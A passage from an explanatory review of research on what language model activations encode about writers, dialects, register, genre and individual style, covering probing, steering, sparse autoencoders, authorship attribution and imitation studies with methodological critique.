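Real writers with known attributes are hard to find in large numbers, and collecting their texts raises privacy concerns, so some researchers use invented writers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments that language models wrote to fit the assigned profiles of 300 invented authors.

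The model studied, Qwen3.5-2B, has a newer design that combines attention with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates at every token. Because the state never grows, it has to compress everything the model has processed so far. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers on values from this state and tested them only on authors whose comments were not used to train them.

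Fu and colleagues predicted age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age of the training authors. Their predictions came within five years of the assigned age for 48% of authors, compared with 24% for the median. They also report better results than guessing the most common category for sex, relationship status and education, three of the eight other attributes they tested.

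Since the test authors were new, the classifiers could not have succeeded by recognising individuals. But the baseline ignores the text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simple word count would have achieved. The synthetic comments may also make the task easier. A model writing as a 65-year-old may mention retirement and grandchildren more consistently than a real 65-year-old would, and another language model may well have learned the same stereotypes of how older people write. Each author also had about 26 comments, more than most conversations contain. The error of six and a half years was measured on invented people, and real writers could be much harder to classify.

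### A nationality assigned in the prompt

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, report one of the highest probe scores for an attribute of the writer. They had Gemma-3-4b-it, a small chat model, write 270 introductions to research articles about language teaching and engineering education. They told the model in each prompt to write as a British or a Chinese academic or student. They used each of 45 prompt templates with three British and three Chinese personas.

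Jackson and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens that the model generated. At layer 18, a linear probe on these averages identified the assigned nationality with 96.8% accuracy in cross-validation and correctly classified all 54 held-out texts. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 50%, so the probe was not simply memorising. A classifier that used only words and word pairs in the finished texts was 37% accurate.

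The probe appears to do much better than the word-based classifier, but the two did not have the same information. The instruction to write as a British academic was still in the context while the model generated the text, so the probe may have recovered the label from the prompt. The word-based classifier had only the finished text. A fairer test would give the model the finished texts without the instruction and probe again.

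The baseline is also far below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because of the study's design. Texts from the same template have similar wording, and each template produced three texts for each nationality. When one British text is in the test set, the rest of its template may contain three Chinese texts and only two British ones. A classifier that mostly learned the topic would then tend to give the wrong answer. Garg advises against calculating a share of headroom when the baseline is this far below chance.

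Jackson and colleagues checked whether the probe worked across different kinds of prompt by training it on one of three families of templates and testing it on another. Accuracy was above 84% in five of the six combinations and 59% in the sixth. These results make it less likely that the probe relied on particular topics, but they do not rule out the prompt as the source of the signal, because the personas were the same in every family.

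When the researchers analysed whole sentences, they found no reliable differences between the British and Chinese texts in grammar or in the use of hedges such as "perhaps". They conclude that the model encodes cultural differences that rarely appear in its writing. The simpler reading is that the model tracks the persona it has to play, with little effect on its prose. In either case, the nationality belongs to a character. A probe for a real writer's nationality would need texts by British and Chinese people, and this experiment does not show that the same direction would separate those texts.

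### Gendered wording and gendered subjects

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) controlled the topic by having GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request, one with features that earlier studies associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I", and one without them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing.

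Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct distinguished two versions of the same request with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5 and over 96% in all later layers. Topic cannot explain this, since the request was the same. But GPT-4 wrote both versions, so the probe detects a style, not a person's gender. A program that counted "maybe" and "we" might do nearly as well. Oddly, the probe was at chance before the first layer, although the averaged token vectors should already have reflected the extra hedges.

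Van Koevering and Field also told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The gender of that name was much harder to recover, with accuracy peaking at 71.7%, even though a list of the names would have identified it every time. The probe probably did worse here because it used an average over the whole prompt, which favors recurring features such as hedges and pronouns over a single name. Averaging can hide a decisive cue that appears only once, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks the information.

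In many other studies of gender in language models, the gender label describes the person the text is about, not the writer. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) probed models such as BERT and RoBERTa on a collection of nearly 400,000 short biographies. The probe had to predict the gender of each biography's subject, which a single "she" may reveal. The subject may also be the writer, since some people write their own biographies in the third person, but the pronoun would be the same if a colleague had written the text.

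The layers followed a different pattern from those in *SocioProbe*. Information about gender became harder to extract through most of the network and was easiest to extract in the final layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared each layer with the same layer of an untrained network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the words. Shortly before the final layer, gender was easier to extract from the untrained network than from the trained one. These results concern how models process words like "she" and "actress", so they don't show whether a model detects that a woman wrote a text without such words, such as a description of a bridge.

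### Dialects

Dialect should be easier to probe than age, because dialects differ in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. But people who speak different dialects also live in different places, and *DialectLLM* (2026) warns that a model may identify a variety of English from place names, currencies or the beliefs a text expresses. Even dialect words can mislead, since "wee", for example, is common in both Irish and Scottish English.

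Parallel texts avoid much of this. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) used the same travel sentences in the dialects of 25 cities and in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. They ran 400 sentences per variety through two multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, and trained linear probes to identify the variety from the activation at a single token.

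The probes identified the correct variety for between 15% and 25% of tokens, depending on the model and layer, compared with 3.8% for random guessing among the 26 varieties. These scores are low compared with the others in this section, but many words are the same in several dialects, and a single token provides very little information. A separate analysis that grouped the activations without using the labels most often mixed up neighbouring cities, such as Rabat and Fes in Morocco.

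Topic is unlikely to explain how easily the dialects were separated, because the sentences are parallel. Repeated authors are a greater concern. Relatively few people wrote the sentences for each dialect, and Sallouh and colleagues acknowledge that personal habits may have made the dialects look somewhat easier to separate than they are. They also trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest, so tokens from the same sentence, whose activations share information, could be in both the training and test sets.

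Sallouh and colleagues mainly wanted to know why models often answer in standard Arabic when someone writes to them in a dialect. One possibility was that the models internally convert dialects into something close to the standard. If so, activations for dialect words would resemble those for the standard more than those for their own dialect. The researchers found no such shift towards the standard or any other variety. A model can therefore retain information about a dialect and still not write in it.

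Their probes did best in the early and late layers and worst in the middle. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a similar pattern in English. It compared activations for matched texts in standard English and other dialects, using nine models with up to 12 billion parameters. The activations differed most clearly at the beginning, where the texts break into different tokens. They became much more alike in the middle layers and moved apart again near the output. The middle layers may mostly represent meaning, which the two versions share.

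But *The Dialect Tax* also found nearly the same curve when it added noise to the standard texts. A difference in activations between a dialect and the standard may therefore reflect unfamiliar spelling as much as recognition of the dialect. A more demanding probe would have to separate dialect from standard English full of typing errors.

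## Register and genre as directions in activations

The same person writes differently in a text message and in a lab report. Linguists have measured such differences in register for decades, and researchers now use those methods to check how well language models reproduce registers. Researchers need probes and steering to find out how models represent register internally.

### Biber's dimensions

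In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published an analysis of 67 linguistic features, such as contractions and past-tense verbs, in 15 written and six spoken registers of English. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes the method. A program counts the features in each text, and a statistical technique called factor analysis finds groups of features that tend to be frequent in the same texts. Each group forms a *dimension*, which researchers name after the purpose its features seem to serve.

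| Dimension | Contrast | Features typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved or informational | Contractions, "I", "you" |
| 2 | Narrative or non-narrative | Past tense, "he", "she" |
| 3 | Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses |
| 4 | Openly persuasive or neutral | "Must", "will", infinitives |
| 5 | Abstract or non-abstract | Passives, "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated in real time or carefully integrated | "That" clauses after verbs |

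Dimension 1 also has features typical of its informational end, such as nouns and prepositions. Take two invented texts of 20 words each, a message and a clinic's note:

> I think I've lost my tablets. I don't know where they are. Could you send me some more by Friday?

> The patient reported accidental loss of the new tablets at home and requires an urgent supply from the local pharmacy.

Nouns are more common than "you" in most texts, so adding up the raw counts would give nouns too much weight. Researchers therefore subtract each feature's average from its count and divide the result by the feature's standard deviation. The table shows this calculation for seven features, using invented averages and standard deviations.

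| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Message | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs of thinking and feeling | 1 (1) | 2, so +1 | 0, so −1 |
| Contractions | 1 (1) | 2, so +1 | 0, so −1 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 2 (2) | 5, so +1.5 | 0, so −1 |
| "You" | 1 (1) | 1, so 0 | 0, so −1 |
| Nouns | 4 (2) | 2, so −1 | 6, so +1 |
| Prepositions | 2 (1) | 1, so −1 | 3, so +1 |
| Adjectives before nouns | 2 (2) | 0, so −1 | 4, so +1 |

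The score is the sum of the first four values minus the sum of the last three. The message scores 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 and the note scores −4 − 3 = −7.

The full dimension has 28 features and needs texts of several hundred words to give stable scores. In Biber's data, face-to-face conversations scored about 35 on average, personal letters about 20 and academic prose about −15. Register accounted for 84% of the variation in the scores.

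A dimension score is a weighted sum of counts, much as a linear probe's output depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. But computing a dimension score doesn't require a language model, so the score also shows how much of a register is visible in the text's surface features.

### How closely models reproduce human registers

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models, some in several settings, continue human texts from their first 500 words. The texts were a varied collection of contemporary British writing. The researchers compared each continuation with the rest of the original on Biber's six dimensions. Human texts also change as they go on, so the baseline was the difference between the two parts of the originals.

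The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts most closely. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well. Many chat models shifted the texts towards the informational end of Dimension 1. Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the chat version's shift on this dimension was mainly in fiction, with little change in news and academic writing. Further training as an assistant may therefore reduce a model's range of registers, although the companies' models also differ in other ways.

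Narrative was among the easiest dimensions to reproduce and Dimension 3 was the hardest. Milička and colleagues describe the shift on Dimension 3 as towards explicit reference, but they label situation-dependent reference as the positive end. In Biber's analysis, the positive features are those of explicit reference, so the real shift may be in the opposite direction.

The models did much worse in Czech, where the best of them differed from the human texts about as much as the worst did in English. This comparison is rough because the Czech analysis used its own set of eight dimensions.

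In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to write conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. The prompts described the situation but included none of the original text. For a conversation, the prompt gave the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, and the topics they discussed. This is harder than continuing, say, 500 words of a sermon, which give the model plenty of examples of how sermons sound.

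Nieth and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the 67 features in 600 model texts with that in 600 human texts. In every register, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt sometimes narrowed the gap but never closed it. Qwen models came closest to the human texts for conversations, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest for research papers and how-to articles.

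Conversation was especially difficult for the models, and all of them wrote versions that were less involved than the real ones. The human texts were transcripts of recorded speech, including any false starts and repetitions. A model asked to "write a multi-speaker conversation" may reasonably produce something closer to a play. A simple classifier using the 67 features distinguished human from model conversations with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for how-to articles.

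The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, so current models may do better. The studies also measure output, and a model can represent a register that it reproduces badly, just as the Arabic models retained information about dialects they rarely wrote in.

### Genre and style vectors

An obvious test would be to train a probe to separate news reports, forum posts, code and encyclopedia articles, but few studies seem to have done this. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) is one of the few papers to address genre in activations directly.

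A probe for genre would have to outperform a baseline that uses only surface features, since brackets alone can be enough to identify a text as code. The best test would present the same content in several genres.

Researchers have more often computed a direction for a genre or style and tested it by steering. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, obtained a direction for fantasy by running a model on fantasy stories, averaging the activations and subtracting the average for general text:

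v = average(fantasy stories) − average(general text)

Subtracting the general average removes the large component that activations tend to share across all kinds of text. If the general average is (10, 1) and the fantasy average is (10, 3), most of the fantasy average is shared with other text. The difference, (0, 2), is the part that distinguishes fantasy.

Jorgensen and colleagues checked which words each vector would make more probable in GPT-2 XL. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and those for sports included "victorious" and "cheering".

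They then gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story and steered the continuation towards another genre. The continuations used more words found only in the target genre's stories and fewer words from the original genre. In an example with the larger Llama-2 7B, a story about a boy kicking a football continued with a magical fairy in the garden.

Counting words typical of a genre does not separate genre from topic, because a story can contain a fairy without following the conventions of fantasy. A better test might be to steer a model towards the form of a news report while it writes a recipe, and check whether the main result now comes first.

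Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, used a similar average but subtracted the average for the other styles in the same collection. For anger, they subtracted the average for joy, sadness and the remaining emotions. Their collections contained restaurant reviews, emotional comments from Reddit, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. The Shakespeare pairs are a better test of style than the reviews because the meaning stays roughly the same within each pair, whereas the reviews differ in sentiment. However, a single word such as "thou" would often be enough to identify the Shakespeare line.

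Classifiers could identify the sentiment of the reviews from Alpaca-7B's activations at the third layer and every later one, and almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20. Steering at these layers made answers to questions such as "How do you define art?" more positive or negative, but had no noticeable effect on answers to factual questions. Steering too strongly sometimes produced nonsense.

### Sparse autoencoders

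Averaging captures everything that distinguishes one collection of texts from another. A fantasy vector may combine magic, castles, the past tense and long descriptions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that tries to split activations into such components. It approximates each activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is at the current token. The term b is the same for every token. The network's encoder computes the f values from the activation, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the f values at zero.

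For example, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) used a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,072 features, compared with the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Only about 81 features are active at a typical token. At "tablets" in Hale's letter, these might include one for medicine and one for polite requests, while a football feature would be zero.

Because each feature is rarely active, researchers can examine the texts that activate it and try to name it. The name is their interpretation, and training doesn't ensure that a feature matches a concept people use. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations.

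### Informal language across nine languages

The word "fire" is literal in "a big fire in London" and slang in "That movie was straight fire". In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used such words to look for features of informal register in Gemma 2 9B. They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian, each using a word in either its literal or its slang sense, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. Because the word was the same in both uses, a feature could distinguish them only through the context.

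Kialy and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the chosen word. For each feature they computed

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

A feature active in 40% of slang uses and 10% of literal ones would have a Δ of 0.3. The lists of the 100 features with the highest Δ in each of the three languages had ten features in common at layer 20 and nine at layer 9. Across 10,000 shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the lists had fewer than one feature in common on average and never more than seven.

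Some of the representation of slang is shared across languages, but most of it is not. At layer 20, 210 features were on only one language's list and 30 were on two. No single feature worked as a general slang detector. For example, 97% of the tokens that activated one feature were slang, but it was active on only 24% of slang tokens.

To test whether the ten shared features affect the model's output, Kialy and colleagues averaged the features' directions and added the result to the model's activations at every token it generated. GPT-4o-mini then rated the formality of completions to openings such as "I think that...". The more strongly they steered in the informal direction, the less formal the completions tended to be, with correlations of about −0.51 in English and Russian and −0.40 in Hebrew. In English, steering strength accounted for about a quarter of the variation in rated formality.

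The vector also worked in six languages that had played no part in finding the features:

| Language | Correlation between steering and formality |
|---|---|
| Japanese | −0.51 |
| Thai | −0.50 |
| German | −0.46 |
| Amharic | −0.44 |
| Hindi | −0.43 |
| Georgian | −0.33 |

Across these languages, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.55 with the strongest formal steering and 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. Relatedness between languages cannot explain the whole pattern. German is related to English and Amharic to Hebrew, but the two largest effects were in Japanese and Thai, which are unrelated to any of the three source languages. Vectors made from random features did not have the same effect.

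The steered texts were more than translations of English slang. Russian completions of a sentence about a film included the Russian word for "bomb", used as praise. In English, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "LIT last night!" under informal steering and with a sentence about meeting interesting people under formal steering.

Kialy and colleagues point out that slang differs from informal register. Slang is a matter of vocabulary, while a text without slang can still be informal because of its loose syntax. Slang and literal uses of a word also differ in meaning and feeling. "Sick" is praise when it describes a car and a complaint when it describes a stomach, so the features may partly represent enthusiasm. Steering changed the formality of whole completions, which suggests that the features represent more than the meanings of particular words, but enthusiastic texts may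 also seem less formal.

Kialy and colleagues suggest that the shared representation may be partly centred on English. About half of the shared features made recognisably informal words more probable, and most of these words were English, such as "dudes" and "vibes". About 10% of the steered completions switched language, usually to English.

The automated judge is another weakness. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with human ratings, but only one person per language gave ratings, for 30 completions each. The human check covered German but none of the other five new languages. A judge trained mainly on English might apply Western ideas of formality to Thai or Amharic, whose grammar marks politeness differently.

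### Showing and telling

Presa and Oliveira looked for features that correspond to techniques taught to fiction writers, such as "show, don't tell", which means conveying emotion through actions and sensations without naming it. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write 60 scenes in three ways: freely, with an instruction to avoid clichés, and with an instruction to show and not tell. In each model, they picked out one feature that was much more active under the instruction to show and not tell.

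The instruction was still in the context while the models wrote, so the feature could have been tracking the instruction itself, as with the assigned nationality in the experiment by Jackson and colleagues. Steering without the instruction is therefore better evidence. When Presa and Oliveira steered Gemma on a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner, the text opened with clinking silverware and a hissing steamer and didn't name anyone's emotions. The change was less clear in Llama, whose steered version included a damp shroud and streetlamps but still stated emotions directly, with "a melancholy veil" and hearts that "weighed heavy". Stronger steering turned Llama's fiction into academic prose.

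Presa and Oliveira also tested defamiliarisation, which describes familiar things as if they were strange, and free indirect discourse, which puts a character's thoughts into the narration without phrases such as "she thought". They wrote 12 pairs of passages for each technique. One feature in Llama produced defamiliarisation in seven of ten trials. The candidate features for free indirect discourse produced defamiliarisation instead. They suggest that free indirect discourse depends on structure and on what the writer leaves out, so it may have no single feature.

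The evidence for "show, don't tell" is mainly sample passages, and Presa and Oliveira leave evaluation by human readers to future work. A control from their emotion experiments shows why such evaluation matters. When they steered Llama with a randomly chosen feature, its output became incoherent, and a panel of five language models classified six of the seven resulting texts as expressing confusion.

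### Medical answers in four registers

If activations mixed register with every other feature, any probe trained on textbook prose would fail on internet comments. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using probes that detect whether a medical answer is correct.

The researchers took 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with its correct answer and a wrong one. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every question and answer in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, abbreviated clinical notes, and internet comments with fillers such as "lol". They then ran the texts through four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the models' activations for the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested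 the probes on all four versions of the other 100.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Textbook AUROC | Average drop in other registers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.733 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.768 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.802 | 0.104 |

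The average fell from 0.775 to about 0.68. Clinical notes caused the largest drop in all four models, and patients' language caused the smallest in three of them. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each register. The average drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on how they chose the layer.

The probes therefore kept much of their ability when the wording changed radically. Some of the loss may have come from the models rather than the probes, because a model that processes a clinician's abbreviations poorly has less information for a probe to find. Mishra and colleagues also tested a model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct, and this measure too was less accurate outside textbook prose, by 0.063. But training the probe on all four registers raised its score in the three non-textbook registers by 0.061 on average, so the probe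 trained on textbook prose had also missed information that was present.

Language models wrote all these versions, which may make the registers more uniform than they are in real writing. Scores dropped by a similar amount, 0.079, when a Gemini model rewrote the texts. On 84 real questions from patients, the textbook probes scored 0.695 with Qwen and 0.680 with Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 with the two Gemma models. Switching to another collection of exam questions could lower scores more than changing the register. One collection lowered the average score by 0.12 and another by 0.21.

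AUROC can also hide an effect of register. Suppose that writing something as a clinical note added a fixed vector r to every activation. The probe's score, w·h + b, would then change by w·r for every answer, right or wrong. The answers would keep the same ranking, so the AUROC within clinical notes would not change. But a cutoff chosen for textbook prose could accept or reject nearly every answer. In one of the models, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A probe for a writer's age could fail in the same way if researchers trained it on essays and applied its cutoff to text messages.

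## Individual style in layers, likelihoods and imitation

Two people of the same age who write in the same register still have different habits, such as Hale's use of "rather" and "possibly". Researchers can test whether a model picks up these habits without asking it to name the writer, since naming the writer also depends on whether the model's training data included text about that person.

### Encoders that match authors

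An *encoder* converts a text into vectors that a program can compare with those of other texts. To make an encoder sensitive to authorship, researchers train it on sets of three passages: an anchor, another passage by the same author (the positive) and a passage by someone else (the negative). A formula s scores how similar two passages' vectors are. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for one negative is

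loss = −ln( e^s(anchor, positive) / (e^s(anchor, positive) + e^s(anchor, negative)) )

If the positive scores 2 and the negative scores 1, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the positive's score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.13. Training on many authors this way moves texts by the same person closer together and texts by different people further apart.

An encoder can also lower this loss by learning what each author writes about. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by taking the anchor and the positive from different academic papers by the same team, and the negative from another team in the same field. Each "author" is therefore a team, whose shared style may differ from that of any one member.

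Kulumba and colleagues compared encoders that shared a starting model, data and loss but used different scoring formulas. One formula averaged the token vectors in each passage and compared the averages. Another paired each token in one passage with the most similar token in the other and added up the similarities. The encoder that compared tokens found 49% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, while the one that compared averages found 12%.

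The two encoders seem to have contained much the same stylistic information. Linear probes recovered features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of "we" about equally well from both. They did just as well on an encoder not trained on authorship, so ordinary pre-training had already made these features available. However, the probes covered only nine kinds of feature, so the encoders may differ in others.

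To find out where the encoders turn such features into evidence of authorship, Kulumba and colleagues used *patching*. They ran an encoder on the negative, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the positive, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the encoder ranked the passages correctly. With averages, the ranking was right more than 75% of the time from layer 10 of 23. With token comparisons, it reached that level only from layer 16. Their explanation is that an average must already separate the authors, so the encoder has to condense the passage early, while comparing tokens lets it refine each token over more layers.

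These layer numbers may be unreliable. If the researchers had replaced the activations at every token, the later layers would have received the same input as for the positive, and the ranking should have recovered at any layer. The failures at early layers therefore suggest that the replacement was only partial or that something else interfered. The test also used only 148 sets of passages from ten teams.

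LUAR, a widely used authorship encoder, compares texts using only its last layer. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) trained a version that instead makes a separate comparison at the initial token vectors and at each of the six layers, then combines the seven results. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right author ranks first among the candidates, 1/2 for second, and so on.

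| Trained on | Tested on | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 0.548 | 0.533 |
| Reddit | Amazon reviews | 0.585 | 0.607 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| Amazon reviews | Amazon reviews | 0.690 | 0.727 |
| Amazon reviews | Reddit | 0.147 | 0.180 |
| Amazon reviews | Fan fiction | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 0.095 | 0.143 |
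| Fan fiction | Amazon reviews | 0.264 | 0.444 |

Using all the layers helped whenever the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, but otherwise helped only for Amazon reviews. Alshomary and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from the encoder trained on fan fiction. The early layers helped on Reddit and Amazon but slightly hurt on new fan fiction, while the later layers mattered most for fan fiction. The later layers may have learned ways of distinguishing authors that work only within one genre.

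All these encoders learned from labels showing which texts had the same author. Their success shows that a network can learn to recognise individual style, but a model trained only to predict text might never use it.

### Measuring surprise

If a model has learned an author's habits, it should assign a higher probability to an unseen book by that author than a model that hasn't. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small GPT-2 models, each trained from scratch on one author's books. The eight authors included Jane Austen, Herman Melville and H. G. Wells. Each model received 643,041 tokens, and the researchers stopped training at the same loss for every author. They repeated the experiment ten times with different samples, and every time the model trained on an author's other books had the lowest loss on that author's held-out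 book.

A model trained on Melville may predict his writing well partly because it has learned about ships. The Oz books are a better test because L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote about the same imaginary country. The publisher attributed the fifteenth book to Baum, but scholars now generally believe that Thompson wrote it. The models trained on Thompson had lower loss on this book than those trained on Baum. The method also correctly assigned one non-Oz book by each author.

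Stropkay and colleagues then retrained the models on altered texts. Models trained on only content words, such as nouns and verbs, reliably distinguished six of the eight authors, and those trained on only function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished five. Function words reveal little about a text's subject, so subject matter cannot explain the whole result. Models trained on only each word's part of speech distinguished three authors.

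Predicting text is therefore enough for a small model to learn one person's habits. But each of these models was trained on only one person's writing, whereas a general model has to adapt to a new writer from the text in its context.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, tested general models without training them on authorship. They first had a chat model paraphrase every text in a neutral style. They then gave a language model the neutral and original versions of one text, followed by the neutral version of a second text, and measured how probable the model made the second text's original wording:

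score(text 2 | text 1) = average of ln p(next token of text 2 | neutral text 2, both versions of text 1, text 2 so far)

The neutral version supplies most of the content, so the example should help mainly through its style.

Suppose the neutral sentence is "Please send another prescription" and Hale's original begins "Could you possibly send". The table shows invented probabilities for Hale's four words after an example of Hale's writing and after an example of a neighbour's.

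| Word | After Hale's example | After the neighbour's example |
|---|---|---|
| Could | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| you | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| possibly | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| send | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average natural logarithm | −0.80 | −1.32 |

Hale's example makes "Could" twice as probable and "possibly" four times as probable, so the whole phrase becomes eight times as probable. With these two candidates, the method would choose Hale.

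Deciding whether two texts have the same author is harder when there are no other candidates, because some texts are easier to predict than others. One solution is to subtract the text's score without any example. If that score is −1.20, Hale's example improves the prediction by 0.40 and the neighbour's worsens it by 0.12. Another solution is to compare the score with scores from ten other texts.

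On one collection of English fan fiction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right author 89% of the time, the best encoder 76%, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 72%. On a collection of company emails, the models were right only 21% to 24% of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but all of them beat the encoders.

A method that used a 24-billion-parameter model's probabilities to decide whether two texts had the same author had an average F1 score of 75% across 11 tests, compared with 70% for the best encoder. Asking a model of that size directly gave at most 57%. So a model's probabilities can contain evidence about authorship that its answers do not reflect.

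Subject matter still affected the scores. On Reddit paragraphs, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 78% and 84% in two tests where topics could vary, but 68% and 69% in the hardest tests, which controlled for topic. Even where the gain comes from style, the model may simply assign higher probability to words that appeared in the example, such as "possibly".

### Writing like a particular person

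A model may use a writer's habits to predict text and still fail to reproduce them when it writes. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave six chat models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of a sixth, and asked them to write the summarised text in the same style. The 400 writers were journalists, bloggers, Reddit users and senders of company emails. Classifiers trained on the writers' real texts then listed the five most likely authors of each imitation. The table shows how often the list included the intended author when Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, wrote the text.

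| Type of text | Writer's real texts | Imitations with five examples | Texts written without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| Reddit | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |

The model's news imitations looked almost as successful when it had seen none of the journalist's writing, probably because the subject of the summary often revealed the author. Examples helped much more with emails and blogs, though those imitations still fell well short of the real texts. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

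These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also had difficulty. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each model received three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different type of product. An imitation succeeded if, as measured by LUAR, it was closer to the examples than the cutoff that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. Every pair of real reviews by the same chosen reviewer met this standard. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, while Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%.

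Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the examples, compared with 58 between the two halves of the reviewers' own texts. Elsewhere it changed a few words, turning a reviewer's complaint about "convincing fitbit" to add a feature into one about "convincing the developers". Prompts that strongly warned against copying barely reduced the number of matches.

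*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) used LUAR to compare imitations of 50 bloggers' posts with the real ones. Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 posts from neutral summaries. For some posts it was given no information about the blogger, and for the rest it was given sample posts, a description of the blogger's style or a comparison with other bloggers.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
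| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Imitations with sample posts and the target's real posts | 0.508 |
| Posts written without information about the blogger and the blogger's real posts | 0.484 |

By this measure, the imitations were less similar to their targets than two random bloggers were to each other. But the samples and descriptions still affected the output. Sawant found that generated posts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for posts imitating different bloggers. Some of this difference may come from the subjects each blogger wrote about, but it is consistent with a model that varies its style for each person while keeping a strong style of its own.

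By contrast, when a language model judge checked the posts for five traits it had found in each blogger's writing, it found 54% of the traits in posts based on a style description and 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Sawant points out that the description and the list of traits came from nearly the same procedure, so the model's posts scored higher for following the description.

LUAR was trained on Reddit comments, so it may exaggerate the distance between a spontaneous blog post and one written from a summary. But *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that a range of verification methods, including some that don't use neural networks, could still distinguish imitations from the target's writing.

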